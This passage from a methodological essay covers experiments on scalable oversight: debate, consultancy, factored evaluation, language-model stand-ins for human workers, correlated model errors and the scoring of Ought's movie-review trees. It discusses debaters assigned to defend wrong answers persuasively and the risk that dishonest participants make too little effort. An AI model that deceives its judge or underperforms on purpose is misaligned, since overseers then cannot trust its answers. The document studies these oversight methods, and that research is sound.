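The judges also differed in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. Uneven skill could produce a ten-point gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy even if the method had no effect. If strong judges are right 95% of the time and weak judges 70% with either method, and the strong ones handle 60% of the debates but 20% of the consultancies, the averages are 85% and 75%. This is an extreme case, and randomly assigning judges to debates and consultancies over the same months would make it unlikely.

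Screening reduces these differences before the experiment starts. Candidates try a few undivided problems with the full context and plenty of time, and the experimenters invite those who can solve them. One problem is too few, because someone who can solve 70% of such problems will fail a single one 30% of the time. With three problems and a pass mark of two, 78% of people at that level pass, compared with 22% of those who can solve only 30%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting such criteria in advance.

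The final test should use fresh problems, preferably from a new source, because workers can learn the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and showed them that answer after each debate. This feedback helped judges improve their strategy, but it may also have made them better at guessing what a writer had in mind. Experimenters should therefore repeat the no-context baseline after training. They should also give lone workers as much practice as the workers in the tree, to avoid comparing trained people with beginners.

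Experimenters should report accuracy for each session as well as the overall average. If accuracy is still rising at the end, a failed tree is only weak evidence about what trained workers could do. Average accuracy can also rise because weaker workers leave. If ten workers average 50% and the weakest four, who average 35%, drop out, the other six will average 60% without learning anything. A separate curve for workers who attended every session avoids this mistake.

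### Pay and incentives

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends measuring effort, for instance by logging active time and revisions. Pay can strongly affect effort, but *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) finds that researchers who study how people make decisions with AI rarely seem to design payments around their research goals.

Paying workers for each finished node encourages them to rush. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this concern in *Writeup*, drawing on OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments, which at first used judges from Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk. Even workers who had passed a screening test tried to finish as quickly as possible. The researchers then found smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Debates still did not work reliably, so careless judges were not the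 only problem. The researchers then developed the rules mostly among themselves.

Piece rates can work when software checks the quality. Khot and colleagues paid $1.25 per question, plus $0.25 if both programs chose a wrong answer, which came to about $15 an hour on average. Most nodes in a decomposition tree have no such check. Experimenters could pay a bonus for a correct final answer instead, but a worker at the bottom of a tree with 121 nodes has so little influence on that answer that the bonus would depend mostly on luck.

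Michael and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of performance and used leaderboards to motivate people. A judge's score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% loses about 0.3 points, while one who gives it only 1% loses 6.6. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

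The second term discourages long debates, in which the debaters could eventually reveal the entire story. Each extra round lowers a judge's score by about as much as raising the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 83% increases it. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges stopped after a single round, before the debaters could answer each other. Michael and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive for accuracy or a compulsory extra round. An experiment's accuracy can therefore depend on a detail of its scoring rule as well as on the method.

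Participants whose job is to mislead need a reason to try hard, because if they make little effort, judges will do well and the method will look safer than it is. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for debaters who defended correct answers and those who defended wrong ones, so someone good at defending wrong answers could come first. They did not penalise debaters for length, because someone who expected to lose might have made a bad argument to finish sooner. Even so, they could not rule out that dishonest debaters gave up too easily or missed a winning strategy.

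The honest side can also underperform. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In at least one, the debater with the correct answer lied because it seemed like the best way to win. Barnes and colleagues point out that it is risky to pay a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and rewarding honest experts for persuading the judge is risky for the same reason. Experimenters can have people alternate between the honest and dishonest roles, so that differences between the two sides' arguments are less likely to come from who made them.

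Stronger incentives are most useful once the basic rules work. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes proposed starting with a few people who would try to break the rules, and perhaps offering prizes for dishonest wins later. The small pilot would reveal flaws unrelated to debate itself. If experimenters offer a large prize too early, they may pay mainly for tricks that exploit a badly worded rule.

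Contractors can now paste a sub-question into a chatbot, which makes it hard to tell whether an experiment is measuring their skill or the chatbot's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI tools can hide poor participant quality and that people in the control groups of online studies are likely to use them. A chatbot could also undo the isolation of workers, for example if somebody uses the same conversation for several nodes. Screen recordings help (Aghayi and LaToza collected 112 hours of them), but a worker can still use a phone. Experiments that depend on unaided human work are safest to run in a supervised room.

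## Using language models in place of human workers

Researchers can openly give the nodes to language models instead of trying to keep chatbots out of an experiment. How to interpret a result then depends on why they used the models.

A *stand-in* is a model that takes a person's place in an experiment because people are slow and expensive. The experiment is still about people, so the stand-in has to succeed and fail where they would. In other experiments, the model is the worker that the finished system would use. In iterated amplification, for example, copies of the model answer the sub-questions. Such a model doesn't have to resemble a person, and the system benefits if it does better than one.

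Suppose one model answers 60% of a set of root questions correctly and a tree of its copies answers 80%. If developers plan to build a supervisor out of this model, the 20-point gain is direct evidence that the supervisor will benefit from decomposition on questions like these. If the model is standing in for human workers, the gain is informative only if people would have written equally good sub-questions and notes. A human tree might have scored 55% because people left out important qualifications. Similarly, a tree that fails because the model formats its answers badly shows a problem with the planned supervisor, but gives no evidence about how people would perform.

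In 2019, Ought used people because models could not yet do open-ended reasoning, and planned to automate the participants' work later. Its trials with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, are now mainly of historical interest, but they measured both task performance and imitation of people. One system split up questions, sent the pieces to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of Complex Web Questions, a collection of multi-step factual questions. On estimation questions, the model's steps matched those of people 15% of the time. A low score for imitation doesn't always mean bad work. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, a person might divide the frog's volume by a cell's volume. A model that divided the frog's weight by a cell's weight would not match, although its method is just as good.

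### Models that pretend to be fifth-graders

The easiest way to make a model act like a less capable person is to tell it to. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared the results of such prompting with reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. They divided the pupils by class into a target group, which got 68.7% of its answers right, and a second group, which got 66.1%.

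Six models answered the same questions as the first group. The prompt told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the pupil might not always be right, but they still scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Stronger models were worse at imitating a pupil. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 98.5%. Balog and Bakken tried writing the whole prompt in Norwegian for two of the models, and the results hardly changed.

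They then limited the model's working memory by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The program then deletes the text, and in the second stage the model answers a question using only those facts. In one version, the model picks four facts before it sees the question. In the other, it sees the question first and picks two facts.

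These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The spread column compares how scores vary from pupil to pupil, and 0 means the two distributions are identical. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for the first group of pupils and for the group being compared.

| | Gap in average score | Difference in spread | Correlation in difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second group of pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.895 |
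| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Role-play | 27.9 points | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Role-play as a below-average pupil | 27.7 points | 0.661 | 0.220 |
| Role-play, with random errors added | 0.1 points | 0.102 | 0.216 |
| Four facts, chosen before the question | 3.7 points | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Two facts, chosen after the question | 23.8 points | 0.475 | 0.455 |

The four-fact memory limit brings the average and spread of the models' scores much closer to those of real pupils. Across all six models, it cut the gap in average score to between 3.1 and 12.9 points. But adding errors at random does about as well on both measures, so neither is evidence that the model reads like a child. With the limit, the models make roughly as many mistakes as pupils do, but most are on different questions from the ones pupils get wrong. None of the six models reached the correlation of 0.409 that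 random guessing achieved. Guessing probably does this well because questions with several boxes to tick are harder for both guessers and pupils.

Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their method limits how much the simulated reader remembers but not how well. The model picks sensible facts and paraphrases them accurately, while a child may remember an irrelevant detail or get a fact wrong. When they had the model list twelve facts and kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model picked four itself.

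The two stages also form a very small decomposition tree, in which one worker reads and then writes a note, and another answers from it. Llama lost at least 24 points when the first worker wrote the note without knowing the question, but only about four when that worker saw the question first, even though that note was half as long. Chu and Shen's agents also benefited from learning the error code before sending the manual's entries.

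### Other ways to weaken a model

Smaller models make more mistakes, but often not the ones a person would make. In EleutherAI's arithmetic experiments, many of GPT-3's failures came from unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps, which are rarely why an adult gets arithmetic wrong.

Cutting a model's reasoning hurts its performance most on problems with many steps, but the model keeps all its knowledge. Without tools, it can't search or run programs, though it can still recite answers it has memorised. A model should normally have the same tools as the people it replaces.

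Experimenters can also describe in detail what the simulated person knows. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers use to practise their lessons. Each child had a profile of skills and misconceptions that it was supposed to keep throughout the conversation. In 130 transcripts with 3,339 remarks by the simulated children, the most common violation was using knowledge that the child should not have had, which made up 37% to 67% of violations, depending on the lesson. The researchers use the term *competence leakage* for both this and the less common case of a child noticing its own misconception. They selected transcripts that contained violations, so these figures can't show how often leakage happens overall.

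They also put models back into situations that had led to leakage before. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 violated its profile again 62% of the time when it was given only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it was also given the earlier conversation. Most nodes in a tree involve only one exchange, which should reduce leakage, but a worker who gets answers back and asks more questions is closer to having a conversation.

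More capable models generally leaked less in these tests, whereas Balog and Bakken found that more capable models imitated pupils less well. The prompts may explain the difference. A profile that lists specific misconceptions gives a model instructions, which more capable models follow better, while "a typical 10- or 11-year-old" doesn't specify which mistakes to make. More reasoning did not help, and with the earlier conversation included, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

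The most direct method is to train the model on what real people did. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the records of many students, then specialised a copy for each individual. In chess, these copies chose the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it role-played the player. The chess training used 100,000 records from 100 players, plus 1,000 from each player to be imitated. The English-writing simulators used far fewer, with 7,800 shared records and 73 for each learner. For comparison, at 90 seconds per node, Ought's 50 participant-hours on Mosaic would have produced at most 2,000 nodes.

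A cheaper option may be a *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that base models predicted what people would say next more accurately and with more variety than the assistant versions of the same models. Base models sometimes go off topic, so the researchers also tried having a base model write several replies and an assistant model choose one. The tests used ordinary conversations, so they don't show whether base models would also make the same reasoning mistakes as people.

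### Stand-ins that write better messages than people

A language model that makes mistakes as often as the human workers it replaces can still distort an experiment if it writes unusually clear notes. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students made while thinking aloud through chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next thought. The model's remarks were longer and more coherent than the students'. After one student said "Two atoms", the model continued with an orderly solution to the whole problem.

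The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average prediction was 69% when it saw only the previous remark and 83% when it had the full problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. The extra background made the model's remarks less like a novice's too, so an experimenter can't assume that a longer description of the situation will make a model a more realistic substitute for a person.

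*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 service tasks with 31 simulated customers. The same AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. Most simulated customers gave more details at the start than people did and complained less when something went wrong. Neither four models fine-tuned to behave like people or users nor a prompt based on the study's findings solved the problem. The prompt made some behaviour more human but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

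Models that volunteer useful details and write in complete sentences would probably make handoffs in a decomposition tree look easier than they are for people. An experimenter can test this by giving the same readers notes written by people and by models under the same length limit. *Handoff loss* is the drop in success caused by passing work on through a limited message. If the readers do much better with the models' notes, a decomposition experiment that uses models underestimates the handoff loss in a human tree.

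### Human and model judges in the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge debates about little-known scientific and technological topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

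Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With only one adviser, who might be arguing for either side, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The results for model judges were mixed.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an assigned belief | 50.3% | 60.1% |
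| GPT-4o, with an assigned belief | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with an assigned belief | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with an assigned belief | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The people gained 16.3 points, but GPT-5.2 started at 84.8% and could have gained at most 15.2. Comparing the percentage reduction in errors is therefore fairer. Debate reduced the people's errors by 28% and GPT-5.2's by 37%, so this model's smaller gain in points is not evidence that it learned less from the debate.

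A high starting score can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma did worse after the debate. Sonnet's drop could be due to chance, but Gemma's was too large to be. People improved after the debate, so a small model that ends up near 50% after reading a much stronger model's arguments is a poor substitute for them.

Another way around the problem is to lower the models' starting scores. Carro and colleagues did this by writing a belief into each judge's instructions, which was true half of the time and false the other half. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then clearly improved, while GPT-5.2 and Sonnet barely changed. The paper's title is therefore too general, since some models did correct themselves.

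Sonnet also differed from people in a way that these starting scores near 50% don't show. Before the debate, it was right 91% of the time when given a true belief and 13% when given a false one. Afterwards, these figures were 93% and 8%, so it had moved further towards its assigned belief. The researchers asked judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. They acknowledge that a judge that doesn't change its mind may just be following the first part of that instruction.

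An experimenter who had used only Sonnet as a stand-in would have concluded that these debates don't help people. The same result is a useful warning about any system that would use Sonnet as its judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the models' training data probably already included many of the facts. Using texts that can't have been in that data would let people and stand-ins start with more similar knowledge.

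### Why copies of a model share errors

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, while two people who misread a question often misread it in different ways. If each worker is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three independent workers is right 89.6% of the time. If the workers are three copies that always fail on the same questions, their vote is right only 80% of the time.

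Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.5 million answers to estimation questions from 15 models. They split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to a question share and a part that varies from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of the shared part and B the variance of the rest, the average of N answers has a variance of

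A + B/N.

More workers reduce only the second term. For a typical model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance, so even an infinite number of copies could remove no more than 9.4% of it. The number of independent answers that would be equally useful is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. With 30 copies and a correlation of 0.906, this is 1.1. Teams of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the errors had been independent and had cancelled out on each question.

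The copies answered separately but still erred together, because some questions misled the model in a consistent direction. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes answers more random, changed team error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture did better than its most accurate member.

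Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. On the main set of questions, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

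People share errors too, though apparently less than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is probably too high, because the answer most of 100 annotators chose was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. Some shared error also comes from difficult cases. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of a model playing the card game Hanabi failed together far more often than independent players would, mostly because they all found the same teammates hard to read.

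Discussion doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven Sonnets went from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement could have come from either the models or the personas. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) likewise found that discussion helped mixed groups of models but not groups of clones.

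Shared errors are a particular problem for trees in which some nodes check others, because one copy of a model may overlook the same mistakes as another. The experiment should include this weakness if the finished system will use copies, but if the copies are standing in for human workers, shared errors may make voting and checking look less useful than they would be with people.

### Checking a stand-in against people

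Before experimenters replace human workers with a language model, they should have people work on a random sample of nodes. The sample should cover every level of the tree and include both easy and hard nodes, and the people should get the same text and limits as the model. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

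Two separate groups of people should do these nodes. The difference between the groups is the *noise floor*, the disagreement to expect even from a perfect stand-in. In Balog and Bakken's study, the two groups of pupils differed by 2.6 points, and the correlation between their question difficulties was 0.895. A stand-in with a correlation of 0.3 matches pupils much less closely than a second group of pupils does, even if its average is right. Without the second group, an experimenter could not tell whether the 0.3 was due to a poor stand-in or to ordinary differences between groups of pupils.

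The experimenters should then compare which nodes each group got wrong and what kinds of mistakes it made. For example, one group may overlook a qualification while another trusts a false argument. Comparing kinds of mistakes requires written answers or more than two answer options, because a question with two options has only one wrong answer.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect small differences between groups. With 200 nodes per group and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four or five points. A difference of that size can matter in a large tree. If all 18 nodes of a tree have to be right, workers who are right 95% of the time succeed with 40% of trees, and workers who are right 90% of the time succeed with only 15%.

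A model may be good enough to replace people at some kinds of nodes but not others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a study with 17,930 turns of conversation to label in twelve ways. Before looking at any scores, the researchers decided to use a model for a label only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. A mid-priced model passed for ten labels. It failed on two rare ones that required judging whether an idea came from the person or the chatbot, so the researchers used a more capable model for those. In a tree, experimenters could similarly let models choose between quotations but have people write the sub-questions.

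*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least about as well as that annotator does. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) addresses the case where the people did not all label the same items. But a model can pass the first test by being more reliable than any individual. That is welcome in a labelling project, but a stand-in that never makes a careless mistake would make a human tree look too good. Experimenters should therefore set limits in both directions, so that a stand-in fails if it is much better or much worse than people.

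Experimenters also need to repeat the check whenever they change the model or its instructions. Balog and Bakken's prompt for a below-average pupil asked the model to get about two-thirds of the answers right. It brought Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, but Llama mostly failed to follow it and stayed 27.7 points away. If experimenters keep the human answers, they can test each new model on the same nodes without recruiting anyone again, as long as they have not published the answers where the new model could learn them.

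## Scoring a tree from many separate judgments

Factored evaluation produces many separate judgments about small steps, whether from people or models, and the experimenters have to combine them into one verdict on the root question. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the movie-review study by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, is a good example to work through because they published the data and a long list of the study's flaws.

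### The movie-review study

For each tree, an expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert's judgment served as the ground truth.

The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and choosing quotations from the review to support them. A different expert read the review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations, such as a passage showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

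At depth 0, the study's no-context baseline, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the root claim with all its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. The judges did not see the review at any depth. Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

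Ought built 51 trees and analyzed only the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Of the 2,722 judgments, 826 were at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where a tree had 4.2 steps on average.

### From judgments to a verdict

Ought's rule scores each step by a chosen percentile of its judgments. For the 25th percentile, the experimenters sort the judgments from lowest to highest and take the value a quarter of the way up the list. The step passes if this value is above a chosen threshold, and the tree passes only if every step does.

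Here is an invented tree with three steps and four judges per step.

| Step | Judgments (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subclaim about the heroine, given quotations | 40, 60, 70, 90 | 40.6 | 55 | 65 |
| Subclaim about the ending, given quotations | 20, 70, 80, 90 | 21.5 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Root claim, given both subclaims | 30, 40, 80, 90 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 60 |

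The tree passes with the median and a threshold of 50%. With the 25th percentile and the same threshold, it fails because of the root claim. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, it fails because one judge doubted the subclaim about the ending. The verdict and the reason for it depend on the percentile and threshold, even though the judgments are the same each time.

Ought wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims. It therefore required *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true, to be above 80%. At each depth, it looked for the settings that met this requirement with the highest *recall*, the share of true claims that the rule accepts.

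| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Other settings give lower accuracy at depth 2. Accuracy is 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a 29% threshold, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and 0.55 with the median and a 75% threshold. Precision is 0.90 with the first setting and 0.60 with the other two.

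The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, but those for depth 2 add up to 49. One of the two extra trees has a true claim and the other has a false one. Without them, the depth-1 rule would have got 31, 32 or 33 of 49 trees right, compared with 34 at depth 2. The apparent benefit of the extra level therefore comes from one to three trees.

### How many trees an experiment needs

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n trees is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 0.69 on 49 trees, this is 0.066, so the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The true accuracy at depth 2 could easily be 0.60 or 0.80, and a difference of four points from depth 1 could easily be due to sampling error.

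This calculation ignores that Ought used the same claims at every depth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Ought did not report how many trees changed from wrong to right between depths. Even in the best case, with three trees improving and none getting worse, the result would not show a real difference, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

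Miller also suggests checking in advance whether a test is large enough to settle the question. If c is the share of trees that one depth gets right and the other gets wrong, and d is the difference in accuracy, an experiment needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (c − d²)/d²

trees to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that c is 20%. The experimenters then need about 150 trees to detect a ten-point difference and about 970 to detect a four-point one. Each of Ought's depth-2 trees took about 32 judgments, so 970 of them would take about 31,000.

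Larger studies have the same difficulty. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on debate with 507 participants. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence of a real effect.

Evans (2020) announced the movie-review study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented on the post that the experiments did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the follow-up work. His assessment is fair on the question of whether depth helps.

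### Settings chosen after seeing the data

Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth by searching for good results on the same 49 or 51 trees it then used to report accuracy. Some settings will do well by luck, and a search tends to find them. If 20 independent rules each decided by coin toss, the best would get about 63% of 49 trees right on average. Ought's settings overlap a great deal, so luck should inflate its reported accuracy by less than in this example.

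At depth 0, for example, judges saw only the claim and did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. The search still found settings with perfect precision, because those settings accepted only two claims and both were true. Two claims picked at random would both be true almost a quarter of the time.

Medical researchers have measured this kind of inflation. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew thousands of simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. The best cut-off for the whole population was a score of 8. In studies of 100 people, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 2 to 21, and the studies overstated the share of depressed people it would catch by an average of 6.4 percentage points.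 With 1,000 people, the average overstatement was 1.8 points. When every study used the cut-off of 8, the average error was less than one point at every study size.

Ought fitted two numbers instead of one, separately for each depth, so its accuracies are probably too high, though nobody can tell by how much from these figures alone. Ought had set a threshold beforehand, but decided that the earlier work behind that threshold was too different for the comparison to be useful.

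The best remedy is to choose the settings in a pilot and use new trees for the main experiment. If there are too few trees for that, the experimenters can hold out one tree, choose the settings using the others, apply them to the held-out tree, and repeat this for every tree. They should also publish the accuracy for the full range of settings, as Ought did, so that readers can see whether a good result depends on one lucky combination.

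Preregistration means publishing these choices before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that it is especially important when models are the participants, because another run takes only seconds and costs pennies. She tested in 2,430 ways whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

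A plan for factored evaluation should include the choices that researchers fix in advance for any confirmatory experiment, as well as how many judges each step will get, whose answers the experimenters will exclude, and which percentile and threshold they will use. If the experiment uses models, Vaccaro would add the exact version, the full prompts, the rules for retrying failed calls, and the number of prompts the researchers tried beforehand.

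Researchers can still depart from the plan if they say so. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists its changes, which include dropping a planned comparison between people and models and excluding participants who read faster than 400 words a minute. Readers can then judge whether any of the changes might have affected the result.

### More judges and more steps

Under Ought's best depth-2 settings, a single sceptical judge could usually reject the whole tree, because the 1st percentile of a few judgments is almost the same as the lowest one. Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of misreading a sound step and giving it a very low score. For a tree with four sound steps and four judges per step, the chance that no judge makes this mistake is 44%. With eight judges per step, it falls to 19%.

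When a step is scored by a very low percentile of its judgments, adding judges mainly makes the verdict harsher rather than more reliable. This also makes trees difficult to compare, because some of Ought's steps had exactly four judgments and others had more. The 25th percentile and the median avoid this problem because they stabilize as judgments accumulate. An experimenter who prefers a very low percentile should give every step the same number of judges.

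The most sceptical judge is still worth listening to, because one person who notices a flaw may be more informative than three who miss it. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and the average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied a similar rule with six language models that judged 492 database queries. A panel accepted a query only if all its members did. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries, but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries, but also fewer correct ones. Model judges also share errors, so adding another may help little. The nine in Kohli's study were equivalent to about two independent votes.

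The same thing happens as a tree gets more steps, because each step is another chance for a sound tree to fail. An experimenter who keeps the settings fixed while testing a wider range of depths may mistake this effect for a failure of decomposition.

Scoring a tree only by its weakest step can also be too lenient. Suppose judges give each of four subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and give the root claim a 90% chance if all four are true. If the subclaims are independent, the argument has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of being sound, even though no step scores below 90%. Multiplying the probabilities accounts for this accumulated doubt, but it also favours arguments with fewer steps, so an expert could raise a tree's score by leaving out a step that the argument needs.

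Researchers face the same choice with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution so that a program can pick the best of several solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared multiplying the scores with taking their geometric mean, which adjusts for the number of steps. With identical scores from one model, the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 problems in one collection and 216 of 500 in another. Their accuracy was almost the same, with 447 correct answers each in the first collection and 372 against 369 in the second. Zheng also replaced one solution with a copy that had a step deleted. Across seven models, this changed which solution was picked more often under multiplication than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

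The right rule also depends on what a score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the product or the lowest score works better when people or language models have judged whether each step is correct. When a score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last step's score works better because it already reflects the earlier steps. Ought's judgments are of the first kind, so its choice of the weakest step was reasonable. But since the rule affects the verdict, experimenters should test it separately from the judges by applying several rules to the same recorded judgments.

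### Where the trees went wrong

Ought examined the errors at depth 2 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It found 9 *false positives* (false claims that the rule accepted) and 12 *false negatives* (true claims that the rule rejected), which would give an accuracy of 0.57. But elsewhere Ought reports a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.59 for the same settings, which fit 8 false positives rather than 9.

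Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives, and eight of the nine included a step that was too complex. In one, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that the subclaims never connected the excitement to the politics. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no quotation could show that the link was missing. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words.

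The most common cause of false negatives, in six of twelve trees, was ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, one review includes a paragraph about the indignities that a film's heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. It might be possible to make such a case with a larger tree. Eight of the twelve also involved mistakes by the expert who built the tree, such as subclaims that were more specific than they needed to be.

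Some of the apparent errors may have been correct judgments. Ought believed that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the false positives, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the false negatives. If the ground truth was wrong in all eight cases, accuracy at these settings would be 0.73 instead of 0.57. That assumption is extreme, but the possible change is larger than any difference between depths 1 and 2. A second expert should therefore read each review and judge the claim without knowing what the first expert intended, and the experimenters should discard claims on which the two disagree.

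Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought thought this meant the task was not clear enough, and that it might be better to start with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises another possibility, that some sub-questions remain matters of judgement on which even experts disagree. Decomposition can still help if the sub-questions are easier than the original question. To tell which explanation applies, the experimenters can ask several people who have read the whole review to judge the same steps. If these people agree, the original judges probably lacked context or clear instructions, and if they don't, the steps are too vague.

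### Rules for the next study

Most of the flaws that Ought lists in its own design suggest a simple rule for later experiments.

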